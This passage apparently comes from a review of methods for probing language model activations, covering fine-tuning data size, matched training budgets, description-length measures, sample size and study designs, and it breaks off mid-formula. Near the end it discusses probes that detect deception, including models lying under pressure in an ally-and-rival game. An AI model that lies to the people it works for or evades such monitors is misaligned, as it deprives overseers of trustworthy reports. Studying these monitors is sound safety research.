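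### Fine-tuning on large and small datasets

Researchers have also compared models after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) to see which tasks make a model lose or gain linguistic information. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) points out that the datasets in these comparisons differ greatly in size. In one common collection, the largest dataset is about 46 times the size of the one for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

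They fine-tuned BERT for five passes over each dataset, then repeated this with 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples. One of their linear probes tested whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. At BERT's last layer, this probe was right 83.2% of the time before fine-tuning. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy changed after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change with full dataset | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
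|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Sentiment | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| Whether two questions match | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

The losses on the two largest tasks are much smaller with fewer examples. Most of the change is in the higher layers. After fine-tuning on all the question pairs, accuracy rose by 1.9 points at layer 2 but fell by 12.6 at layer 7 and 27.0 at layer 11. The probing task was the same throughout, so these are real changes in the activations, but it would be wrong to attribute all of them to the nature of the fine-tuning task.

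Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on equal amounts of data encode almost the same linguistic knowledge whatever the task, but their figures don't fully support this. With 7,000 examples each, the models fine-tuned on grammaticality and on implication differ by about 15 points, so the task clearly matters too. It makes sense that learning to judge grammar would help a model notice swapped words. Which task does more damage can also depend on the amount of data. The question task does more damage than the implication task with the full datasets, but less with 7,000 examples. Repeated runs varied by about one point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

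Because each model made five passes over its data, a larger dataset meant both more varied examples and more training steps (updates to the model's weights). To separate these two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned on each of the two largest datasets for a single pass, then trained the models with 7,000 and 2,500 examples for the same number of steps. For the question task, that meant about 52 passes over the 7,000 examples. At the last layer, the gap between the full-data and 7,000-example models fell from 23 points to 0.1. Across all layers and both probing tasks in this test, no small-data model differed from its full-data counterpart by more than 2.9 points.

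Another comparison supports the same explanation. The probe's accuracy was 73.3% after the model had made one pass over all the question pairs and 54.1% after five, even though the later passes added no new examples. The number of steps therefore seems to matter much more than the variety of examples, at least for these two tasks and up to the number of steps in a single pass.

Finally, they tested whether a second round of fine-tuning could undo the effect of the first. When they alternated between grammaticality and sentiment tasks, the probe scores moved to the levels typical of whichever task came last. But fine-tuning on a paraphrase task with 3,600 examples did not undo the effect of the full question dataset, which is about a hundred times larger. So when a model has been fine-tuned several times, its probe scores may mostly reflect the largest round, even if that round was not the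 most recent.

### Two recent designs

Zhang and Bowman trained one model per condition, and Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated only a few of their runs. They also did not control for the effect of further training on ordinary text. Two studies from 2026 address these gaps.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, asked why language models trained on computer code can help predict human brain activity. One explanation is that code teaches abstract structure that also exists in language. Parra trained 25 small models, five on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. He used ridge regression to predict brain recordings from each model's activations. Like a labelled probe, this regression needs fitting, but its target is a brain response rather than a property of the text. All the models had activations of the same width and used the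 same recordings, which rules out a mismatch in the fitting data.

The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual brain responses, averaged over the models' layers.

| Brain dataset | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

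The code models score above zero, but hardly better than untrained ones, so their scores are not evidence that learning code made them more like the brain. The English models clearly outscore the code models on the first two datasets, but not reliably on the others. Their advantage over untrained models is less certain. Every English model outscores every untrained one on those two datasets, but with only three untrained models, the difference does not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

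Parra matched the architecture, tokenizer, training procedure and maximum number of steps. The number of passes over each corpus still varied, from 0.35 for assembly to 6.8 for Python, where only 36% of the files were distinct. These differences make it difficult to compare the code models with one another. They are less likely to explain the gap between English and code, because the C models made almost as many passes as the English ones (1.0 and 1.2) over a corpus with no duplicates, yet scored only 0.079 on Pereira-243. The English models' training text also contained many of the words in the test sentences, but when Parra replaced every content word in the stories with an invented one and trained new models, they scored about as high as the original English models.

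Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, studied a smaller change to the training text. They continued training Llama-3-8B on research abstracts, news, YouTube comments or a mixture. To this text they added copies of sentences with nouns, verbs, adjectives or all three swapped for related words, so "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". For each set of conditions, they trained a control model on the same original sentences, repeated until the number of examples matched.

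They then fitted linear probes to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. At the final layer, accuracy rose by 1.76 points over the original Llama model when the replacement words came from a dictionary, and by 1.46 when another language model chose them. Accuracy also rose by 1.52 points in the control models. Without that comparison, the gains would look like an effect of the new words. Replacing all three kinds of word using a dictionary had the clearest additional effect, 0.45 points, but that figure has no confidence interval of its own.

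The control models had the same source text, number of examples and training objective as the models they were compared with, but they saw exact repeats where the other models saw new versions of sentences. Any remaining difference could therefore come from variety in general rather than from related meanings. Adding a control with unrelated replacement words would help to separate these two explanations. The study also trained only one model for each of its 96 conditions, so unlike Parra's design, it can't show how much a result would vary with another seed.

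### Why researchers can't match everything

"The same amount of training" can refer to tokens, documents, steps or loss, and equalising one often makes another unequal.

| What researchers match | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed | How many different documents the models saw, and how often |
| Unique documents | The number of passes, and so the tokens and steps |
| Training steps | The tokens in each step, the variety of text and how much the models learned |
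| Final loss | The text and training that each model needed to reach it |

The first three are related:

```
tokens processed  =  steps × tokens per step  =  unique tokens × passes
```

Parra's C and assembly corpora contain the same 2.8 million functions, but the assembly versions have about 2.8 times as many tokens. If both models process the same number of tokens, the assembly model is trained on fewer of the functions. If both make one pass through their corpora, the assembly model processes far more tokens and, with batches of equal size, takes more training steps.

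Matching models on final loss creates a different problem, because a model that learns quickly has to stop early and so sees less text. Equal loss may also be meaningless when the models have different training objectives. Zhang and Bowman report perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. After 5 million sentences, it was 1.0 for the autoencoders, 9.1 for the best translation model and about 81 for each direction of the two-way language model. Copying a sentence is easier than predicting one, and the autoencoders' near-perfect score didn't make their activations better for tagging.

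Even with the same documents and steps, one objective can get more out of repeated text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared models that predict the next token with masked diffusion models, which fill in randomly hidden tokens. They measured loss on new text rather than probe scores. To describe the value of repetition, they used

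```
effective tokens  =  U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))
```

where U is the number of unique tokens and R describes how slowly repeated text loses its value. R is about 15 for next-token prediction and about 500 for masked diffusion. After 50 passes over 100 million tokens, both models have processed 5 billion, but the formula gives about 1.5 billion effective tokens for the first and 4.8 billion for the second. Next-token prediction did better early in training, and masked diffusion overtook it after many passes. A probing study of the two objectives could likewise depend on the number of passes.

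Models are easiest to match when only their architecture differs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained all models of the same size on the same number of tokens in the same order, and three of the architectures used identical batches. The final loss could then vary between models, because it was one of the results of the comparison.

When researchers study the effect of the training text itself, some controls are incompatible by definition. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. Their bilingual models trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in another language. An English-only model can match either the 1,500 English steps or the total of 3,000, but not both.

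Mukherjee and colleagues therefore made both comparisons. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured how differently the models placed 1,000 other concepts on scales such as red to white. They subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different seeds from each of these differences. When the models shared English documents, the median remaining difference was 0.16 with English steps matched and 0.53 with total training matched. When the documents were separate, the medians were 0.18 and 0.32. All four values are above zero, so neither the amount of English nor the total amount of training can fully explain the effect of the second language. But the estimated size of that effect depends on which amount is matched, and differs more than threefold when the documents are shared.

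## Should a score include how many examples the probe needed?

In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech tests, an untrained network came close to a trained language model when the probes had all the labels, but fell far behind when the probes had only 1% of them. Researchers disagree about which result better measures the two representations. If a score should measure how much information the activations hold, the probe should get as many labels as possible, and any effect of the number of labels is an error. If it should measure how easily a probe can extract that information, it should take into account how many labels the probe needed.

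### The case for the best probe and the most data

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe that outputs probabilities gives an estimate through its loss. If it gives the correct label a probability *p*, its loss on that example is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. On new examples, the average loss can't fall below the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Therefore

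```
information  ≥  H(T) − average loss of the probe
```

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T without the activation.

For a label with two equally common values, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.40 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.60 bits about the label. If more examples or a larger probe lower the loss to 0.25 bits, the bound rises to 0.75 bits. The activations haven't changed, so the first estimate was too low. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can build, however complex it is.

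This approach gives "information" a precise meaning that doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit on the probe or its data. It is especially useful for showing that information is absent, because a weak probe can miss what a better one would find.

Part-of-speech results for 11 languages show how large the errors can be. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations identify both the word and its context, so in theory they can't hold less information than fastText's vectors. Yet in Turkish, the probe's loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT failed to beat fastText in six of the 11 languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to probes being hard to fit on a finite sample. The number of labels doesn't explain the pattern on its own, since BERT did better in Marathi with 2,997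 labelled words and worse in Finnish with 162,584.

If BERT gives every sentence different activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the same is true of any untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Perfect probes would therefore do equally well on BERT and on such an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers work on defining ease of extraction.

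### The case for ease of extraction

An encrypted message shows why ease matters. It holds the same information as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but in practice nobody without the key can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue for a measure that depends on what the reader can do. They choose a family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

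```
I_V(R → T)  =  H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)
```

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach with the activation R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. Under this definition, processing can create usable information, as when someone decrypts a message or a network turns a sentence into activations from which a linear probe can predict the tense.

This definition does not include the number of examples. H_V is the loss of the best probe in the family, which a researcher could find for certain only with unlimited data. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitably limited families, the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Usable information therefore depends on the type of probe by definition, while any effect of the number of examples still counts as error.

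*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this measure to compare representations. It also describes a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds to another. Ghorbani similarly tested whether a layer improved predictions from the motion estimate.

Voita and Titov go further and include the number of fitting examples in the score. They argue that if activations have a clear structure with respect to a property, a probe should be able to find that structure from a few examples. Two representations that give the same final accuracy may differ greatly in how many labels the probe needed. This difference matters in practice because labels cost money, and it can separate trained from untrained networks where mutual information can't.

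However, the number of labels a new probe needs does not measure how hard it is for the model to use a property. The model's later layers developed alongside the earlier ones over a long training run, so they may easily use a pattern that a probe needs thousands of labels to find.

### Description length, step by step

Voita and Titov's measure comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). In probing, the data are the labels.

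Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With the version called online coding, they proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a type of probe, a fitting procedure (including its random seed) and a division of the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, the cost of a guess at chance.
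3. Both fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
5. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

```
L  =  t₁ · log₂ K  −  Σ (i = 1 to S−1)  Σ (j = tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)  log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)
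```

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels, and yⱼ and hⱼ are the label and activation of example j. Nobody actually sends anything. The researcher fits the probes and adds up the losses.

Each block is a test set for the probe that encodes it, so memorising earlier labels helps only if it improves predictions of new ones. The total code length is roughly the area under the curve of loss against the number of fitting examples. The code is shorter when the probe learns quickly or ends with a low loss.

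### Real labels and random labels

Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, a language model with a word layer that ignores context and two layers that use it. They fitted small neural networks to about 950,000 words, each labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total number of labels sent. For comparison, they also gave each distinct word a random tag that it kept in every sentence.

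| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the word layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags because the probe could memorise one tag for each word, whereas the real tag of a word such as "love" depends on the sentence. But random tags follow no pattern, so the probe had to learn each word separately, and the code was 75% longer than for the real tags. At the context layers, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher for the real tags, and the code for the random tags was five to six times as long.

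Description length was also less sensitive to how Voita and Titov set up the probe. In eight of ten settings, accuracy at the word layer was higher for random tags than for real ones, but the code was shorter for real tags in all ten. Accuracy ranked the first context layer above the second with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and below it with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while code length ranked the first layer ahead with all five seeds. A different method of calculating description length, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

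They found a similar advantage in comparisons with an ELMo model whose context layers had random weights. On another part-of-speech dataset, the probe scored 97.8% with a 192-kilobit code on the trained model's first context layer, and 95.7% with a 294-kilobit code on the random model's.

These are strong reasons to prefer code length to accuracy when a dataset is large enough for both scores to be near their maximum. They don't show that code length is stable when the number of labels changes, because Voita and Titov varied the probe and the seed, not the size of the dataset. The early blocks can also be unreliable, since Zhu and colleagues found that a probe fitted to very few labels sometimes needs more bits to encode the next block than random guessing would, especially if the labels are unbalanced.

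Researchers still use the method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both present description-length probes as a solution to the problem of interpreting accuracy.

### Why the ranking can still change

Description length takes the number of labels into account, but the result still depends on where the dataset ends. Suppose that two representations, A and B, have labels with two possible values, so the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each. After that, the costs differ:

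| Labels | Cost per label, A | Cost per label, B | Total so far, A | Total so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 900 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 820 | 550 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2,620 | 2,800 |

B's code is 270 bits shorter with 1,000 labels, but A's is 180 bits shorter with 10,000. After the first 1,000 labels, A saves 0.05 bits per label, so it takes another 5,400 labels to make up the 270 bits, and the two codes are equally long at 6,400. With a dataset of 5,000 labels, description length would therefore still rank B first, although a probe fitted to just 1,000 of them already has a lower loss on A.

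Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found this kind of reversal in ELMo when they used Voita and Titov's code with two sizes of fitting set. The code lengths in the table are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 examples | Code length, 461 examples | Loss, 474,838 examples | Code length, 474,838 examples |
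|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| First context layer | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| Second context layer | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

The word layer had the shortest code with 461 examples and by far the longest with 474,838. A researcher with only the small set might conclude that context makes parts of speech harder to extract.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, early losses still affected the ranking after 31,936 examples. With that many examples, a probe on the raw pixels had a loss of 0.10, and a probe on an eight-number summary of each image had a loss of 0.13. The summary nevertheless had the shorter code (4,898 to 5,002) because it had been much easier to learn from at the start.

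### Fixing the loss instead of the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss, ε, and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it. Write L(i) for the expected loss on new examples after fitting on i examples. They define two measures:

```
ε sample complexity         =  smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε
surplus description length  =  Σ (i = 1, 2, 3, …)  max(0, L(i) − ε)
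```

Sample complexity is the number of labels a probe needs to reach a given level of performance. Wu and Wei, for example, report how many labels a probe needs to reach an AUROC of 0.80. Surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss on each label that exceeds a target ε. Once the loss reaches ε and stays there, a larger dataset no longer changes the result.

If the dataset is too small to reach the target, both measures give only a lower bound. With a target of 0.1 and 461 examples, Whitney and colleagues obtained only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers, so they could not rank them. With the large set, the first context layer reached the target at about 238,000 examples and the second at about 475,000, but the word layer did not reach it. Their surplus lengths were 2,765, 7,070 and more than 40,883, respectively. Reporting that there are too few labels to decide is more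 useful than giving a ranking that would change with more data.

But the researcher now has to choose the target, and that choice can also reverse the ranking. In the example of A and B, a target of 0.30 bits gives a surplus of 520 bits for A and 250 for B, so B is better. With a target of 0.20 bits, A's surplus is 620 bits, while B's has reached 800 and is still growing, so A is better. With real models, the target error also determines which of Wu and Wei's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needs fewer labels on the truth task.

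For practical applications, Whitney and colleagues recommend taking the target from the system's requirements. If an object detector needs to be right 80% of the time, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target. This shows that the target is achievable, but the large model's loss depends on how much data it was trained on, so dataset size can still affect the result indirectly. Both measures also depend on the type of probe.

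Setting the target at the lowest possible loss causes another problem. Whitney and colleagues describe surplus description length as bounded in this case, but Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, argue that it grows without limit if the probe's weights can take continuous values. In a standard approximation, a probe with *d* weights has an excess loss of about *d*/(2*i*) nats after *i* examples, so its total excess loss over *n* examples grows like (*d*/2)·ln *n*. A target slightly above the lowest loss avoids this because the probe reaches it after a finite number of examples.

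### Reporting the whole curve

Pimentel and Cotterell propose defining information as a function of the number of examples. They compare two predictors fitted to the same *n* examples, one that uses the activations and one that uses only how common each label is. The difference between their losses is the information the representation provides at *n* examples. It starts at zero and, as *n* grows without limit, approaches the usable information for that type of probe, or the full mutual information if the type is flexible enough.

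In between, the value can be negative. When probes for grammatical relations between English words were fitted on very few examples, those using representations from BERT and similar models predicted worse than the label frequencies alone, because they had so many weights that they overfitted. With fastText's shorter vectors, the value was positive even then. For parts of speech in English, random word vectors provided much less information than fastText's at first but slowly came close to them as examples were added.

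This partly settles the dispute, since the end of the curve estimates how much information a given type of probe can extract, and the rest of the curve shows how easily the probe extracts it. After 100 labels, the values are about 0.20 bits for A and 0.50 for B. After 1,000, they are about 0.80 and 0.75. Each ranking is correct at its own fit size, but no single summary number shows that the ranking changes.

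### How many examples does a comparison need?

Whichever measure researchers prefer, they need enough data to tell a real difference from chance. Zhu and colleagues developed a method for estimating the number from a small pilot study. The researcher fits both probes on the pilot data and records their accuracies, R₁ and R₂. A result from learning theory limits how far a fitted probe's accuracy is likely to be from that of the best probe of its type. If both probes are within half the observed difference of their best accuracy, the true order must match the observed one. Solving for the number of fitting examples gives

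```
n  =  2 · ln(2|F| / δ)  /  (|R₁ − R₂| / 2)²
```

where |F| is the number of possible probes and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With their values for a linear probe on BERT, this comes to about 384 divided by the square of the difference. A difference of 0.13 therefore requires about 22,000 examples, and half that difference requires four times as many.

Zhu and colleagues then checked the recommendations with a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. They used McNemar's test, which is based on the test examples that only one of the two probes classifies correctly. If the probes are equally good, each should be right on about half of these examples. They estimated power by repeatedly drawing samples of test examples and counting how often the result was significant. The test set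 was always a quarter the size of the fitting set.

| Comparison | Task | Difference in accuracy across pilots | Recommended fitting examples | Smallest tested fitting set with enough power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and BERT damaged by training on scrambled text | Swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe (fixed word vectors) | Tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
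| Linear probe and small neural network on BERT | Sentence length | 0.025–0.049 | 40,001–148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear probe and small neural network on BERT | Swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 801,472–7,757,460 | None up to about 65,500 |

In the first three comparisons, every recommendation was well above the size that gave a power of 0.8. In the fourth, even the largest fitting set showed no clear difference. Zhu and colleagues call this a collapsed comparison and advise against using the recommended number. When the pilot difference is tiny, they suggest repeating the pilot on other samples to see whether any difference persists.

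The method is cautious, but its results are unstable. For BERT and GloVe, a pilot with 1,024 test examples gave a recommended size of about 304,000 fitting examples, while a larger pilot with 4,096 test examples gave 4.6 million. The second pilot happened to find a difference of only 0.009, and squaring such a small number magnifies any error in it.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. Zhu and colleagues calculate the number of possible probes as 2³² multiplied by the number of weights. But if each of 769 weights can independently take 2³² values, there are 2³² to the power of 769 possible probes, and the same formula would require about 356 times as many examples. The recommendations are therefore better treated as a rule of thumb, supported by the power simulations rather than by the bound.

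High statistical power also can't show that a ranking will hold at other fit sizes. In the example of A and B, the losses are 0.80 and 0.50 bits when the probes are fitted to 100 labels. A large test set would almost certainly confirm B's lead at that size, but A leads when both probes are fitted to 1,000 labels. A pilot that fits each probe at several sizes can reveal such a change if the loss curves start to converge within the range it covers.

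## Which designs separate the fitting data from the representation?

To compare two models fairly, researchers can fit their probes on data of the same size and kind, then repeat the comparison with fresh samples. Because the models stay frozen, researchers need to record the activations only once, and refitting a linear probe many times takes little compute. Matching the fitting sets rules out differences in their size and content as causes of an observed difference between the models. Researchers need further tests to determine whether the remaining difference depends on the fit size, the corpus or the particular sample drawn.

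### Matched subsampling

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Find the condition (a model, layer, checkpoint or prompt) with the smallest fitting set, counted in independent documents. Its size is the largest that all the conditions can share.
2. Set aside the same test items for every condition, and keep their documents out of the fitting data.
3. Draw many samples of the chosen size by picking whole documents. Balance the labels, and keep the mix of known cues, such as length and format, the same in every condition.
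4. Fit a probe to each sample. Tune the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) separately for each condition and sample, without using the test items.
5. Score every probe on the test items. For each draw, subtract one condition's score from the other's, then report the average difference and its spread over the draws.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at several fit sizes and with a second corpus.

Subtracting one model's score from the other's within each draw works best when both models are given the same documents, because an unlucky sample then tends to lower both scores. Suppose five draws give model A AUROCs of 0.84, 0.81, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.84, and model B 0.80, 0.78, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.79. A's scores vary by up to 0.06, which is more than its average lead of 0.04. But A is ahead in every draw, by 0.03 to 0.05, so the lead is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

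The condition with the fewest documents allows only one sample at its full size, so it has no spread to report. Draws that reuse most of the same documents also make a result look too stable. If each draw takes a share *f* of the available documents, the spread over draws is roughly √(1 − *f*) times the spread over fresh samples, or 0.45 times when each draw takes 80% of them. It's therefore better to use samples no larger than half the smallest fitting set, which leaves room for at least two samples with no document in common.

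Regularisation needs separate tuning for each model and number of fitting examples because the same setting can restrain probes by different amounts. In the widely used library scikit-learn, the setting C multiplies the total error on the fitting examples, while the penalty on the weights stays fixed. Doubling the number of examples without changing C therefore halves the penalty's relative influence. A probe also needs smaller weights when the model's activations are larger, so the same penalty restrains it less.

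A second corpus can reveal problems that resampling the first one can't. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fitted probes to tell human-written German texts from AI-generated ones. On two Gemma 3 models, probes fitted on newspaper articles tended to score human-written short chat messages as more AI-like than AI-generated ones, with a median AUROC of about 0.37. Probes fitted on the chats and tested on the articles had median AUROCs of about 0.60 to 0.73. Some features that mark AI writing in a newspaper evidently mark human writing in a chat. A study that sampled only newspaper articles could therefore report a very stable difference between two models that would not hold for chats.

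### Crossing model, fit size and corpus

In a crossed design, researchers fit a probe for every combination of model, fit size and corpus, so two of each give eight scores. The AUROCs below are invented, and all the probes share one test set.

| Fitting corpus | Fit size | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 200 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| News | 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
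| Chats | 200 | 0.74 | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| Chats | 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 | +0.04 |

The model effect is the average of the last column, +0.005. The size effect is the average score with 20,000 examples minus the average with 200, or 0.885 − 0.730 = 0.155.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. With chats, model and fit size do not interact, because both models gain 0.16 from the additional examples and A leads by 0.04 at either size. With news, A gains 0.20 and B only 0.10, so A overtakes B.

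When there is an interaction, no single score difference describes the models. The four differences between A and B run from −0.08 to +0.04, but their average of +0.005 makes the models look equally good. A's probe does better on chats at both fit sizes, while on news it does worse at the smaller size and slightly better at the larger one. With more than two fit sizes, the table becomes a set of learning curves, one for each model and corpus.

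Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. If each score has an independent random error of size *s*, the difference between two scores has an error of about 1.4*s*, and an interaction, which combines four scores, has an error of 2*s*. A study may therefore need twice as many draws to measure an interaction as precisely as a difference.

Some interactions also depend on the scale of the score. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so gaps tend to shrink as both scores approach it. Laubrock uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory that stretches out this end of the scale:

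```
d′  =  √2 · z(AUROC)
```

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so d′ is 0 at chance and has no upper limit. In the worked example from Wu and Wei's law, whether the gap between models shrinks depends partly on the scale. As the number of labels grows from 500 to a million, the 72-billion-parameter model's lead over the half-billion-parameter one falls from 0.214 to 0.117 in AUROC but rises slightly in d′, from 0.82 to 0.89. A reversal, like the one with news, remains on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

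### Refitting the probe or freezing it

If the conditions share an activation space, as different prompts to one model do, researchers can either refit the probe in each condition or fit it in one and freeze it. Refitting tests whether the property is decodable in each condition, while freezing tests whether a direction that worked in one condition still works in another. Because a frozen probe's weights stay the same, any change in its score on otherwise identical test items must come from a change in the activations.

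Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares refitted and frozen probes on the same trials. In the ally-and-rival game on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu refitted a truth probe on the ally trials under each of the 15 system prompts and scored it on the rival trials. He also froze the probe from one reference prompt and applied it to the other 14.

| | Refitted probes | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on rival trials, lowest to highest of the 14 prompts | 0.080–1.000 | 0.875–1.000 |
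| AUROC under the prompt with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy on held-out ally trials under that prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Median difference in AUROC between prompts with similar rates of lying | 0.335 | 0.025 |

The frozen probe ranked the same activations almost perfectly, so the AUROC of 0.080 came from the refitted probe and not from a loss of information. Equal fit sizes did not prevent the error. Each refitted probe had more than 4,000 weights but only about 350 ally trials to set them, so many directions could separate those trials. The true bit and the expected answer also coincide on ally trials (aliasing), so fitting on those trials did not favor a direction that works on rivals.

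The activations did change between prompts, though. Jayabahu measured how far they moved from those under the reference prompt. From layer 16 onwards, they moved further on rival trials than on ally trials under all 14 prompts. The frozen probe's scores show only that the truth remained readable along one direction. He also tried a single reference prompt, and the frozen probe's accuracy on ally trials fell to 79% in the worst case. A different reference might have given a wider range.

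### How much of a score can the fitting prompts explain?

Jayabahu supports his argument with a larger study, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), in which the prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The researchers fitted 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. The model read factual statements after an instruction to be honest and again after one to be deceptive, and each probe learned to tell the two cases apart. The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens each probe read. They scored all the probes on the same validation data and divided the variance in AUROC among these four factors.

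| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The model and the validation data were the same within each column, so the 70.6% measures how much the probes differed, not how much any model changed. The facts and the instructions are both part of the fitting set, and together they account for about 73% of the variance on Gemma. Natarajan and colleagues call only the facts "training data" and conclude that the instructions matter far more.

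The figure is specific to this study because a factor's share of the variance depends on how widely researchers vary it, and these instructions covered many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. Every set of facts had about 200 statements, so the analysis doesn't measure the effect of the size of the fitting data.

The effect can be large, as it was on one of the ten test datasets, which contains lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew. A probe fitted with the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374 on these lies, while one fitted with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. The researchers picked the better probe after seeing its results on that dataset, which may slightly inflate its score. However, when they chose a probe using only half of the data, they picked the same one in nine of ten random splits. A below-chance score on these lies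 is therefore weak evidence about the model, since a different fitting prompt can raise the score well above chance.

### Testing each checkpoint's probe on the other

Researchers can fit a probe on each of two checkpoints of one model, A and B, and test both probes on both checkpoints. The table shows invented AUROCs for five patterns of results, all with the same fit size, documents and test items.

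| Fit on A, test on A | Fit on A, test on B | Fit on B, test on A | Fit on B, test on B | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | One direction works for both checkpoints |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Both checkpoints carry usable information, but in different directions |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The property is harder to decode from B at this fit size |
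| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | B still has the information, but fitting on B did not find it |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B has A's direction and another one that B's own probe uses |

Laubrock made this comparison for six open-weight base models and the assistants that their developers made from them. The summary measure was the average loss from using the other checkpoint's probe. If S(A→B) is the score of a probe fitted on A and tested on B, then

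```
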